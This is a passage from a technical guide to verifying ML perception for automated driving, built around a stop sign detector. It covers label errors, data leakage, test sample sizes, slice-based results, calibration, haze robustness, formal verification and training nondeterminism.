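Subtracting the 2% of wrong labels from the measured error rate doesn't give the true one. If a model disagrees with 2% of the labels, it may be that every disagreement is a labelling mistake and the model made no errors. But the model may also have repeated all the labelling mistakes and made its own errors elsewhere, which gives a true error rate of 4%. *Data Leakage Detection and De-duplication in Large Scale Geospatial Image Datasets* (2023) found models for aerial pictures that reproduced wrong labels from their training data.

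Missing labels are especially dangerous because they can hide missed detections. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 pedestrians, of whom the annotators labelled 900. The detector misses nine of those and 50 of the 100 unlabelled ones. The measured miss rate is 1%, but the true rate is 5.9%. This is plausible because small or half-hidden people are hard for both annotators and detectors to spot.

Developers who recheck labels only where the model seems wrong will bias the result in the model's favour, because each correction can only remove an error. They should also check a random sample of the cases the model seems to get right.

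The per-sign limit of 999 in 1,000 makes label checking easier because the team needs a correct list of the physical signs on the test route, not a perfect label in every frame. Someone can drive the route and compare the signs with the road authority's records.

### Error rates in well-known datasets

Wrong labels are common even in datasets that thousands of researchers use. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used a program to flag suspicious labels in ten test sets, then asked five online workers to check each flagged label, or a sample of them in the largest sets. They did not check the unflagged labels, so the error rates they report are minimums. Volkov and colleagues checked all of ImageNet's validation images and found about twice as many errors as Northcutt and colleagues had. Penquitt and colleagues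 relabelled four datasets for object detection, including the street scenes of KITTI and Cityscapes.

| Data | What the new labels revealed | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Ten test sets (2021) | At least 3.3% wrong on average, from 0.15% to 10.1% | Order of models unchanged in the two sets examined |
| ImageNet validation images (2026) | About 12% wrong; 33.3% show several classes | Up by at most 1.2 points for models trained on ImageNet, by 5 to 6 for multimodal language models |
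| KITTI (2026) | 41.5% of visible objects unlabelled | One trained detector fell from 74.7 to 26.7 |
| Cityscapes (2026) | 11.1% of visible objects unlabelled | Six detectors gained 2 to 10 points |

The KITTI figure includes objects in regions that the original annotators had marked to be ignored. When the count is limited to objects at least 40 pixels high that annotators recognised with high agreement, the missing labels amount to 2.4% of the original number. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025), an earlier check of pedestrian labels, found 228 unlabelled pedestrians in 1,497 KITTI images. The estimate ranged from 42 to 683, depending on the minimum size and the required agreement. A label error rate is therefore hard to interpret without the rule for what annotators should have labelled.

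Penquitt and colleagues conclude that rankings of detectors stay largely stable after labels are corrected, but the ranking on KITTI changed. Grounding DINO, which finds objects from a text description, rose from fourth place to first among six detectors. The detectors trained on KITTI had probably learned to leave out whatever its annotators left out. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) reports that correcting the data also considerably changed the rankings of programs that turn questions into database queries. Even a stable ranking is of little use to a safety engineer, who has to compare one model with a fixed limit.

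Test sets made of difficult cases need the most careful checking. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, ran 66 classifiers on ImageNet's validation images and kept the 1,892 that all of them got wrong. Of those with a clear verdict, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all images. A team that collects its detector's failures as a "hard" test set will also collect labelling mistakes. It is safer to choose hard cases by their conditions, such as fog at night, and to relabel anything chosen because a model failed on it. Human review of model failures can work. ImageNet-A, a set of such failures from which people then picked clear pictures, had about 10% wrong labels, no more than ImageNet itself.

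Programs that search for label errors help with repairs but can't replace the audit. In tests by Penquitt and colleagues, the simplest method worked best. It lists a detector's most confident detections that have no matching label. On KITTI, it found 62% of the label errors, and 57% of its warnings were correct. It did worse on the other three datasets.

### How test data leak into training

Even perfect labels give a false result if information about the test data reaches the model during development. Engineers call this data leakage, and it has several common routes:

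- **Near-duplicate frames.** The Bochum researchers kept all thirty images of a sign in one portion, but Hawkins doesn't mention doing so. Drawing the 20% for internal testing at random would leave only about two of the 1,728 signs without an image there, and practically every test image would show a sign from the training data.
- **Shared places.** Two cars film the same junction on different days. The pictures differ, but the buildings, trees and road layout are the same.
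- **Shared people.** One patient's scans end up on both sides of the split, so a model can recognise an old fracture or an implant instead of the disease. The same can happen with drivers in a system that monitors drowsiness.
- **Processing before the split.** A developer makes ten foggy versions of each photograph and then divides them at random, or fills missing values with an average that includes the test data.
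- **Repeated use of one test set.** Suppose 20 candidates each detect 95% of signs, and their errors are unrelated. On a test with 400 signs, the luckiest will score about 97%.

Exact copies occur too. In one public dataset of aerial images, 93.45% of the official validation images were also in the training portion.

Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception*, interviewed ten practitioners at one car maker. All six who prepared data or built models had encountered data leakage in industry, personal or academic projects. One had caused it by pooling the images from all vehicles and randomly assigning 70% to training and 30% to validation. Constantly re-splitting the data also caused leakage, because it leaves no data unseen by the model. In one pilot study, the team leaked data deliberately because it had too little data, and never released the model.

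The practitioners often noticed leakage because a score looked too good, for instance in conditions with few training pictures. They said they had caught the problem long before production, but they couldn't report cases that nobody noticed. One system designer did not consider leakage at all, regarding it as a matter for implementation. The study covered ten people from one company, so it can't show how common any of this is. Still, the random split is an easy mistake to make because textbooks recommend it for independent samples.

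### How much leakage inflates a score

A test score inflated by a few points wouldn't look suspicious. In *Don't Test Where You Trained*, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) examined NAVSIMv1, a benchmark for models that plan a car's path directly from sensor data. In its standard split, 89.6% of the test scenes lie within four metres of a training scene.

The team trained each model twice, once on the standard split and once on a new split by region. They compared both versions on 7,941 scenes that neither had trained on, although the standard version's training data often included other drives through the same places. The three models with sensors scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower out of 100 when trained on the regional split. A baseline without sensors, which can't recognise a place, lost 1.5 points, so the different mix of training data explains only part of the loss. For the model with the largest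 loss, the gap between the two versions was 6.9 points where a training drive had passed and 0.7 points elsewhere.

That model scored zero in 5.4% of the scenes after standard training and in 10.6% after regional training. A zero is a complete failure, for example a planned path that left the road or hit something. These failures nearly doubled, although the difference in the average score looked modest.

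Poh and colleagues also scored each version on its own split's test set, as in a benchmark, and the drop was only 0.3 to 2.1 points. But the two test sets differed in difficulty. A team that re-splits its data and sees a small change can't conclude that leakage was harmless without comparing both versions on the same scenes.

Earlier work had found the same problem in models that draw road maps from camera images. In *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023), all the methods tested performed significantly worse when the training and test data came from separate places. Models can keep the same ranking despite leakage, as they did for Poh and colleagues. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) likewise notes that leakage may make the measured performance unreliable without changing which model is chosen.

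Overlap between training and test data is sometimes acceptable. If a shuttle drives only one mapped route, testing on that route is reasonable, and the model may even benefit from memorizing the layout. The result supports a claim about that route as it was at the time, and roadworks could invalidate that claim.

### Splitting by place, person or time

The split should copy the difference between development and use. A detector for all British roads will meet new places, and a hospital tool will meet new patients. The following order avoids most leaks:

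1. **Decide what must be new in the test.** For the stop sign detector, this is the physical sign and its surroundings. For a scanner tool it is the patient, and perhaps also the hospital.
2. **Group the raw recordings.** All frames that show the same place go into one group, whatever the date or driving direction. All scans of one patient go together.
3. **Assign whole groups to the three datasets.** Do this before balancing classes, filling in values or making synthetic versions. Every altered picture stays with its original.
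4. **Separate by time as well if conditions change.** The test recordings should then be later than the training recordings.
5. **Calculate averages, scaling factors and similar settings from the development data alone**, and apply them unchanged to the test data.
6. **Search for remaining overlap** and set a limit for it.
7. **Freeze the split.** New recordings from a known place join that place's existing group.

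For the last check, Babu and colleagues' interviewees use GPS positions and image similarity. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes searching with perceptual hashes, short fingerprints that barely change when a picture is slightly altered. Comparing images can miss a junction filmed from the opposite direction, and comparing GPS positions won't find a copied picture that has no position data.

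Splitting the data by region changes the mix of conditions. Poh and colleagues reduced the overlap to 0.2% and kept all four cities in every portion, but the share of test scenes from Las Vegas rose from 33.5% to 55.6%. A team that splits this way has to check afterwards that each portion still covers the required conditions. If a recording links two groups, for instance because one driver appears in two cars, the team must merge the groups or drop the recording.

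### Controlling access to verification data

Even when the data are split well, verification data give a fair score for the selected model only if they played no part in selecting it. Hawkins therefore calls for people outside the development team to create them.

The custodian should store the independent test data where developers have no access, run the test for the developers and log every run. The contract should state how many attempts the developers get. Telling developers only that the model failed reveals little about the data, but once they have seen the failed pictures to repair the model, those pictures belong to the internal test data. The custodian then needs new pictures from other places for the next attempt.

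The labels for training and verification data also need some separation. If one supplier labels both sets under the same mistaken instruction, the model will learn the mistake and score well on the test for repeating it. An independent team can work from the same written definition of a stop sign, but somebody should compare its labels with the real signs.

### Why independence often cannot be shown for large pre-trained models

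The team can do all these checks only if it has the training data. Hawkins starts training from the parameters of a model built for an autonomous truck. If the truck's recordings came from the same roads as the verification data, the detector may perform better on that data than it will on other roads. The team can rule this out only if it obtains a list of where the truck's recordings were made.

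For a large model trained on billions of pictures from the web, such a list rarely exists outside the supplier, and even the supplier may not know where each picture was taken. The Bochum images have been public for more than a decade, so a large model may well have trained on them, with their labels. Failing to find a copy proves little when nobody can search the whole collection. (What to demand from suppliers is a matter for the section on supplied models.)

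The best remedy is to make new recordings after the model's training has ended and keep them private, so that the model can't have seen those pictures. It may still have seen the same junction in somebody else's photograph, so for most roads the team can claim in the safety case only that the pictures are new, not the places. The team should not use the same model to propose labels for the test, because annotators tend to accept suggestions and the model's mistakes could then count as correct answers.

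## Testing the trained model

A test with accurate labels and no leakage can still be too small to support its conclusion. If a test has ten different stop signs, about the average per class in the Bochum test images, a detector that misses a quarter of all stop signs still has a 6% chance of finding all ten. A perfect score on ten signs therefore can't show that a detector meets a requirement to confirm 999 of 1,000.

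### How many signs a test needs

Suppose a detector misses a share p of all stop signs, and its misses are independent from sign to sign. The chance that it finds all n signs in a test is then (1 − p)^n. For 95% confidence, a detector that breaks the limit must have at most a 5% chance of passing. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives:

n ≈ 3 / p

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To show a miss rate below one in 1,000, the detector therefore has to find 3,000 different signs without a miss.

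This test is hard on good detectors. One with a true miss rate of one in 10,000, ten times better than required, would still fail about a quarter of the time. Allowing a few misses helps, but the test then needs more signs:

| Misses allowed | Signs needed to show fewer than one miss in 1,000 | Chance of passing at a true rate of one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 74% |
| 1 | 4,750 | 92% |
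| 2 | 6,300 | 97% |

The tester has to choose a row before the test. A tester who sees one miss in 3,000 signs and then adds another 1,750 gives a bad detector a second chance to pass. The signs also have to be a random sample of those the car will encounter, so the simple formula doesn't apply to a test with difficult cases added.

### Frames from the same encounter

A camera may film one sign 100 times, so 10,000 frames can come from only 100 encounters. Their value as evidence depends on the correlation ρ between frames of the same encounter. It is 0 if misses are unrelated, and 1 if the detector finds a sign either in every frame or in none. Survey statisticians estimate the effective sample size like this, where N is the number of frames and m the number of frames per encounter:

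effective cases = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, the 10,000 frames carry as much information as about 200 independent cases (10,000 / 50.5). If all the frames were independent, finding the sign in every one would show that the miss rate per frame is below 0.03%. With 200 effective cases, the same result shows only that the rate is below 1.5%.

A faster camera hardly helps, because each encounter can contribute at most 1/ρ cases, which is two here. Ten times as many frames from the same 100 encounters would still amount to about 200 cases.

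The team can't tell from a test without misses how misses cluster, so it has to take ρ from an earlier, worse version of the detector, or assume that ρ is 1 and count encounters. Counting encounters is safer, and it is the right count for a per-sign limit anyway. Encounters can also be related to each other. If a team films 3,000 signs in one wet week in one city, the encounters share the weather, the camera and the local habits of putting up signs. The same formula works for these larger groups, with a town or a day in place of the encounter.

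### Targets too low to test

The lane-keeping system that Shahbeigi and colleagues studied must have a probability of at most 10^-8 per hour of leaving its safe area. By the 3/p rule, showing this on the road would take 300 million hours without a failure, or 34 years for a fleet of 1,000 cars driving day and night. Human drivers on German motorways have a severe accident about every 130,000 hours. Showing that the system matches them would take 390,000 hours, which the same fleet could drive in 16 days. After retraining, the count starts again unless somebody can justify carrying over the old evidence.

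The practical solution is to give the model a target that a test can support, such as one miss in 1,000 signs, and to meet the lower target through the rest of the system. If the car relies on a map as a backup, the team still has to show how the map's gaps relate to the camera's misses. Directly testing a combined target of one missed sign in a million would take three million signs, so the team has to support this part of the argument with reasoning as well as test counts.

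A simulator can easily generate three million approaches to a junction, which gives an excellent estimate of the failure rate in the simulator. This doesn't reduce the number of real signs needed to find out how much the simulator differs from the road.

### Results by slice

The 3,000 signs support a claim about the average, but the suggested replacement for MLR2 requires the limits to hold separately at each level of rain, fog and so on. The tester therefore needs results for slices, which are subsets of the test data that share a feature. These invented results cover 4,000 signs:

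| Fog | Signs | Missed | Observed miss rate | Highest rate compatible with the result (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,400 | 0 | 0% | 0.09% |
| Low | 400 | 0 | 0% | 0.75% |
| Medium | 150 | 1 | 0.7% | 3.1% |
| High | 50 | 3 | 6% | 14.8% |
| All | 4,000 | 4 | 0.1% | 0.23% |

The observed average miss rate is exactly one in 1,000, but the detector misses 6% of the signs in high fog. Only the slice without fog meets the limit with 95% confidence. For low fog, the team needs to test more signs, since nothing indicates a problem. Testing more signs won't help in high fog, because the detector misses too many of them.

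Each sign has only one fog level, so four levels with 3,000 signs each require 12,000 signs. The team can also use these signs for the rain and glare slices if it chooses them well. However, testing the 25 combinations that cover all pairs of conditions would require 75,000 signs.

One option is to set a looser limit for rare slices. If 1% of stop signs appear in dark fog, a miss rate of 2% there uses a fifth of the overall allowance, and testers can show that the model meets this limit with 150 signs and no misses. However, anyone who drives in dark fog then faces twenty times the permitted average risk of a missed sign. The vehicle's engineers, not the testers, should decide whether to loosen the limit.

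The team needs no statistical correction if it requires every slice to pass, because a detector with one bad slice has at most a 5% chance of passing that slice. But it does need a correction if it tests 20 slices and then approves the car for whichever ones passed, because up to one in 20 of the bad slices would pass by luck.

### Whether confidence scores are reliable

The decision software may use the detector's confidence scores, for example to weigh the camera against the map. Detections with a score of 80% should then be correct about 80% of the time. A model with this property is well calibrated.

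The usual measure is the expected calibration error. Testers sort the detections into groups by score and compare the average score in each group with the share of detections that are right. They then average these gaps, weighting each group by its size. Here is an invented example with 1,000 detections:

| Score | Detections | Average score | Share right | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
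| Above 90% | 700 | 98% | 97% | 1 point | 0.7 |
| 70% to 90% | 200 | 80% | 65% | 15 points | 3.0 |
| Below 70% | 100 | 60% | 40% | 20 points | 2.0 |

The expected calibration error of 5.7 percentage points understates how overconfident the detector is in the two lower groups, because most detections are in the top group. The one-point gap in the top group could be due to chance alone, but the 15-point gap is too large for that, since the sampling error with 200 detections is only about seven points either way.

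A model can have a low calibration error without being useful. The program from the first section that always answers "no stop sign" is right 96% of the time, so if it always gave a confidence of 96%, its calibration error would be zero. The calculation also leaves out signs that a detector misses, because a sign without a predicted box has no confidence score.

Errors can also cancel out within a group. Suppose all detections in a group have a score of 90%. Nine tenths of them come from sunny frames and are right 95% of the time, while the rest come from fog and are right 45% of the time. The group as a whole is right 90% of the time, so its calibration gap is zero, even though the score in fog is twice the actual accuracy. A calibration requirement should therefore apply to slices as well. If the decision software only checks whether a score exceeds a fixed threshold, the team can probably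 omit the calibration requirement, because the limits on missed signs and needless braking already cover the effects of poor calibration.

### Response time

If the vehicle's engineers allow 30 milliseconds per frame, a detector that averages 20 may still be too slow, since one frame in 100 might take 200. The requirement should limit the share of late frames and the number that may be late in a row. The 3/p rule applies here too, with the same warning about related frames. Late frames tend to cluster because some steps, such as removing overlapping boxes, take longer in crowded scenes like busy junctions, where a delay in detecting a stop sign would matter.

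Testers should measure the speed of the whole component, from the camera picture to the final output, on the car's own chip while it is hot and running the other software. Hawkins lists a related ISO/PAS 8800 requirement to identify the differences between the development and target environments and evaluate their effect on safety. Numerical precision can also differ. Developers often store a model's parameters as less precise numbers so that it fits on a small chip. This can change the model's answers, so the team has to repeat the accuracy tests on the converted model.

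### Altered images and the haze result

Robustness requirements cover more image variations than testers can photograph. Testers can instead alter existing images in steps, use a program to search for alterations that cause an error, or try to prove that no such alteration exists within a stated range.

Altering pictures in steps produced the haze result in Hawkins's example, where the chosen model reached the required mAP of 0.9 up to a haze level of 0.5. The method comes from Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*. Their program replaces each pixel value x with

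(1 − ε)x + εC

where C is the colour of the haze and ε is its level. At 0 the picture is unchanged, and at 1 only the haze colour is left. For each picture, the program tests the model at the middle of the range and keeps the half in which the answer turns from right to wrong. After nine such steps, it has located a change to within 0.002.

At a haze level of 0.5, the contrast between the sign and its surroundings is half what it is without haze. Paterson, Wu and colleagues call the haze level, ε, a proxy for the density of the haze and don't convert it into visibility, but basic optics allows a rough conversion. In uniform fog, the share of an object's light that reaches the camera directly falls exponentially with distance, and visibility is commonly defined as the distance at which 5% is left. Half is left at 23% of that distance. A haze level of 0.5 therefore corresponds to a visibility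 of about 350 metres for a sign 80 metres away, and about 195 metres for a sign 45 metres away, the distance at which the car has to start braking.

Weather services define fog as visibility below 1,000 metres, so this is fog, but not dense fog. At a visibility of 100 metres, the haze level is 0.91 for a sign 80 metres away and 0.74 at 45 metres. It drops to 0.5 only when the car is 23 metres from the sign, which is too late for comfortable braking from 30 miles per hour. If "high" fog in MLR2 includes a visibility of 100 metres, the result doesn't support the requirement.

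Even this conversion is generous because it considers only the loss of contrast. Real fog also leaves drops on the lens and scatters headlamp light. It hides distant objects more than near ones, whereas the formula reduces contrast equally across the whole picture. That simplification is reasonable for a close-up of a sign, but not for the street scene in which a detector has to find the sign.

It is also doubtful whether the result concerns a stop sign detector. Hawkins calls the chosen model "Model 3b". In *DeepCert*, model 3B sorts close-ups of 32 by 32 pixels into seven German speed limits. Stop signs are not among its classes, and it doesn't locate signs, so it has no mAP in Hawkins's sense. If Hawkins's curve shows this model, the 0.9 is probably its accuracy, which would mean that it already misclassifies one sign in ten at a level of 0.5. Hawkins wanted to illustrate a procedure,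 so this uncertainty matters little there, but nobody should reuse the 0.5 as evidence.

One speed limit class seemed almost unaffected by haze in the two most accurate models, because both models assigned a picture of nothing but haze to that class. A tester who looked only at recall would have considered it the most robust class.

Two papers from 2025 give stronger support for testing with altered images. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) examines models that assign every pixel of a street scene to a class, such as road or pedestrian. The models' performance on artificially degraded pictures correlated very strongly with their performance on real pictures taken in difficult conditions. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) also reports positive correlations between matching artificial and real conditions, such as fog. Both papers conclude that photographing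 real bad conditions is unnecessary.

A correlation across models shows that altered images rank candidates in roughly the right order, but a safety requirement needs evidence that a model has the same miss rate on altered and real images. If every model missed five times as many signs in real fog as in artificial fog, the correlation would be perfect, but the artificial miss rate would be far too low to use for acceptance. Altered images are good for choosing between candidates and for finding the level of alteration at which performance starts to drop. For acceptance, the team needs some images taken in real fog with measured visibility.

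### Searching for failures

Tests that add haze in fixed steps can miss a harmful combination, such as slight blur with low contrast. A search program can look for such cases. The best-known method, projected gradient descent, calculates how each pixel affects the model's error, changes every pixel slightly to increase that error, and repeats this while staying within the permitted range. The same idea works when the program adjusts a few weather and lighting settings instead of individual pixels, which usually gives more realistic pictures.

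Searching for inputs that make a network fail can prove that it violates a requirement, but not that it meets one. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports on a yearly competition in which each program receives a network, a range of inputs and a condition that the outputs must meet. The program must either prove that the condition always holds or produce a counterexample. A deliberately simple entry, which combined projected gradient descent with a quick attempt at a proof, found 1,007 counterexamples in the main part of the competition, compared with 1,182 for the winner. But on a set of problems whose designers had hidden counterexamples from this kind of search, the simple entry found none and the winner found 45.

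The number of failures found depends on how hard the program searched, so it is no estimate of the miss rate on the road.

### What a formal proof covers

Formal verification can rule out failures within the range it examines. The leading programs start with a permitted range for each pixel and calculate, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value that each part of the network can produce. Suppose the score for "stop" can't fall below 2.1 and no other score can rise above 1.7. The network then classifies every picture in the range as "stop", including untested ones. If the calculated score ranges overlap, the program splits the problem into smaller cases and tries again until it reaches a result or runs out of time.

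The best results from 2026 vary greatly between problems:

| Network | Permitted inputs | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance, 13,000 parameters | Ranges of five values describing the aircraft | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Traffic sign classifiers, 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | Each pixel changed by at most 1 to 15 levels | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small object detector, pictures of 52 by 52 pixels | Small changes to the picture | 66 | 0 | 6 |
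| Indoor object classifiers, up to 7.4 million parameters | Tiny camera movements, such as 0.01 millimetres | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters | Changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A proof is possible even for a large network, as VGG-16 shows. The type of network, how it was trained and how wide the permitted range is matter more than size alone. The traffic sign classifiers learned from the Bochum images, and the better two classified 96.45% and 95.28% of the German test images correctly. Yet in at least 36 of the 45 problems, a slightly changed picture breaks the required condition. The problems use only three pictures per classifier, which is too few to show how common this is. These classifiers are also unusual in that nearly all their parameters are either +1 or −1, which saves computing power.

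*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), lists the same networks for these five problems. The same program won in both years, and the number of competing programs rose from seven to 13. Researchers at Stony Brook University built the runner-up, a newcomer, in two months with an AI coding tool.

The aircraft networks are the most convincing use of the method, because each of their five inputs has a physical meaning. A proof can cover every state of the aircraft within a stated range, such as an interval of speeds. Some of these problems took days to solve when researchers first posed them, and the programs now have a time limit of about two minutes for each.

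For camera pictures, the permitted range rarely corresponds to real driving conditions. A proof that holds for camera movements of 0.01 millimetres is correct but has little relevance to a car. Robustness to small pixel changes also doesn't predict robustness to weather. For one picture in *DeepCert*, two models withstood the same tiny change to all pixels, but one withstood haze up to 0.45 and the other only up to 0.23. The condition being proved can also be narrow. For the small object detector, it only requires at least one box to keep predicting the right object, so a proof doesn't rule out additional false detections.

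Ranges with a physical meaning are possible for pictures too. Paterson, Wu and colleagues treated the haze level as a single unknown and proved at which levels the model's answer stays correct. They did this only for their two smallest models, which classified 82% and 85% of the test pictures correctly, and only for 30 pictures of one class. The proven levels always agreed with those from ordinary tests. They ran only the ordinary tests on Model 3B, so if that is the model in Hawkins's example, the example contains no formal proof for it.

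Training a network so that proofs succeed more often tends to make it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues include six networks trained this way. On small photographs in ten classes, the best of them classified 85% correctly, but a program could prove only 60% to be both correct and stable when each pixel changed by up to 2 of 255 levels. For changes of up to 8 levels, accuracy was about 57% and the proved share about 35%. Ordinary networks classify well over 95% of these photographs correctly. Such a loss of accuracy would put a stop sign detector over a limit of one miss in 1,000.

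Verification programs also make mistakes. In the main part of the 2026 competition, the fourth-placed program gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one. Another program reported proofs for all 200 problems in a set where the winner reported 123. It is hard to tell whether the extra proofs are right, because the set's designers had removed the problems with known counterexamples. The organisers want to require proofs that a separate program can check. Until they do, a safety case should rely on at least two independent verification programs.

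Most of these proofs also assume exact arithmetic, while the car's chip rounds its numbers. Ladner and colleagues warn that counterexamples very close to the limit may or may not hold depending on how the network is executed. The team should ask for an output margin large enough that rounding can't reverse the result.

Finally, each proof about pictures shows only that small changes to one picture do not cause errors. Even with proofs for 3,000 test pictures, those pictures are still a sample of what the car will meet, so the 3/p rule still limits any claim about performance on the road. For the stop sign detector, it seems better to spend most of the effort on real pictures, altered images and searches. Formal verification suits small networks with few, meaningful inputs, such as one that decides how hard to brake.

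### Equal scores, different behaviour

Many different models usually fit the training data equally well, and an ordinary test can't distinguish between them. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues called this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They trained the same image classifier repeatedly, changing only the random numbers used in training. The resulting models had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test pictures but differed much more on altered ones, such as pixelated pictures. They found a similar effect in models that screen photographs of the eye when the photographs came from a type of camera not used for the training data.

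*DeepCert* shows that models with similar test scores can differ in how well they handle haze and contrast changes. Its models 3A and 3B classified 98.8% and 98.4% of the test pictures correctly. The difference is about 16 of 4,110 pictures, and the full set shows only 137 physical signs, with thirty pictures of each, so the two scores are practically equal. Yet 3A did better in light and moderate haze, while 3B did better when the haze level was above about 0.7 and when the contrast changed.

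The two better traffic sign classifiers from the competition also swapped places abroad. The one that was slightly ahead on German signs got 81.5% of Chinese signs right, against 83.9% for the other. They differ in design and picture size, so training chance isn't the only possible cause. But a buyer who had compared only the German scores would have picked the worse model for China. (Both lost at least seven points on Belgian signs, a reminder of how little a German score proves about Britain.)

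A tester can respond by comparing all candidates with acceptable scores on the slices and altered images that matter for the hazards. If they differ widely in fog, the training data don't determine how a model behaves in fog, and the team should add foggy examples before choosing a winner. This works only for conditions that somebody thought of testing. Two models may still differ on signs with graffiti if the test contains none. (How to control the variation between training runs is a matter for the next section.)

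### Explanations as evidence

Explanation methods are meant to show what a model relies on without testing every condition. The most common kind colours the parts of a picture that influenced the answer. If the coloured area is the pole or the white line at the junction instead of the stop sign, the detector may fail where that feature is missing. Such a picture might also have helped with the pneumonia model described earlier.

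Saliency maps are useful hints but poor proof. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced models' learned parameters with random numbers and found that some popular methods still produced much the same maps. Such maps can't reveal what a model learned. Even an accurate map shows only which parts of an image influenced the output. If it highlights a stop sign, it doesn't reveal whether the model responds to the octagon, the lettering or just the red, and a model that responds just to red will also brake for red advertising boards. People also tend to accept a map that looks sensible, particularly if the developers chose the examples.

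Changing the scene gives stronger evidence. A tester can erase the sign from 500 pictures but leave the pole and the road markings, then count how many detections remain. The tester can also paste signs onto unusual backgrounds and count how many the model no longer detects. The team can set a limit for each count, and a reviewer can repeat both tests. A safety case can use explanations to justify which slices the team tested, but the acceptance decision should rest on the results for those slices.

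## Controlling the training infrastructure and supplied models

The training infrastructure (the hardware, libraries, scripts, settings and storage that turn data into a trained model) needs requirements of its own, because even thorough tests of the finished model can miss faults in it. The test programs often run on the same libraries and processors as the training, so a fault there can make the test score wrong. Tests also cover only a sample of inputs, so they can miss a fault that affects only a few kinds of image. The quality model by Siebert and colleagues lists mainly capacity and speed for this infrastructure, so a safety project has to add correctness and reproducibility.

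### Faults that cause no error message

Ordinary software often crashes when it receives nonsense. Training rarely does, because it adjusts the parameters to whatever numbers arrive. For the stop sign detector, faults like these could reach the model unnoticed:

| Part | Possible fault | Effect on the model | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-loading script | Eight loading processes start with the same random seed | The "random" fog is the same in all eight, so the model sees less variety | Count repeats among the prepared pictures |
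| Library version | An update changes how pictures are scaled | The model learns from sharper pictures than the car supplies | Compare old and new output pixel by pixel |
| Random seed | The starting parameters are unlucky | The miss rate is higher than in most other runs | Train several times |
| Parallel arithmetic | Processors add numbers in a different order each time | Tiny rounding differences grow over thousands of steps | Repeat a short run and compare the parameters |
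| Processor | A defective chip returns a wrong product | A wrong update spreads to all the other processors | Repeat the same step on another chip |
| Stored checkpoint | After a crash, the script restores the parameters but not the position in the data | The model sees some pictures twice and others never | Log which pictures each step used |

(A checkpoint is a saved copy of the parameters from which training can resume.)

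Most silent faults seem to be in the code around the model. *torchtest2* (2026) describes a program that checks a model before training. The paper reports that such a program could not catch 21 of 27 silent bugs from two public collections. One script shuffled the pictures and their labels separately. Another calculated accuracy from tables whose shapes didn't match. Errors in calculating accuracy are especially bad for a safety case because a poor model may get a good score. Somebody had noticed and reproduced all 27 bugs, so they can't be used to estimate how common silent faults are.

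### Identical runs, different models

Pham, Qian and colleagues trained the same network 16 times to sort small photographs into 100 classes, using the same type of processor and the same data, with all random seeds fixed. The 16 models' accuracy still ranged from 77.3% to 80.2% (*Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems*, 2020).

The differences came from the software and the way it used the hardware. Several processes prepared pictures in parallel, and the order in which they finished could change the order in which the model trained on the pictures. The library also timed several ways of doing each calculation and kept the fastest, which could vary from run to run. Processors also added numbers in varying order, which can change the sum because computers round after every addition. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4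 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

Accuracy on pictures of camels ranged from 38.1% to 90.5%, the largest gap for any class. These percentages match 8 and 19 right answers out of 21, so the class probably had few test pictures. The small sample explains part of the gap, but a slice such as dark fog also has few pictures. In a survey of 901 researchers and practitioners, 83.8% didn't know or weren't sure that software and hardware alone could cause such differences.

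Two years later, *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, by Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, reported smaller effects on overall accuracy. With fixed seeds, the accuracy of a different network on the same collection of photographs had a standard deviation of 0.17 to 0.28 percentage points, depending on the processor. But results for small groups varied much more. In a set of celebrity faces, they were least stable for men and older people, who had the fewest positive examples.

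The largest study, Coakley and Gundersen's *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026), kept hardware and software fixed and changed only the seed. It covered 186 experiments with 100 seeds each, or 18,600 training runs. One small image classifier averaged 91.2% accuracy, with 1.2 points between its best and worst run. After ten passes through the data, the gap was 11 points, so short trial runs can greatly exaggerate the variation. On average, one image classifier in 100 did unusually badly for its type, compared with almost three in 100 among models that forecast things like traffic and weather. Image classifiers with high average accuracy didn't reliably have a small spread between runs.

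Variation between training runs makes comparisons unreliable, though an unlucky run isn't dangerous if the team tests the model before release. Suppose a detector's accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.3 points between runs, and a new training script improves its average accuracy by 0.5 points. If the team trains once with each script, the new one will look worse about one time in eight. If the team averages five runs per script, this happens about once in 240 comparisons.

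### Bugs in training libraries

The compiler in PyTorch, a widely used training library, rewrites a model's calculations to make them faster. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects 116 confirmed bugs in which the compiled model gave wrong results without warning. About a fifth involved calculations that overwrite existing data. If two parts of a model share memory and the compiler doesn't account for this, one part may use an outdated value.

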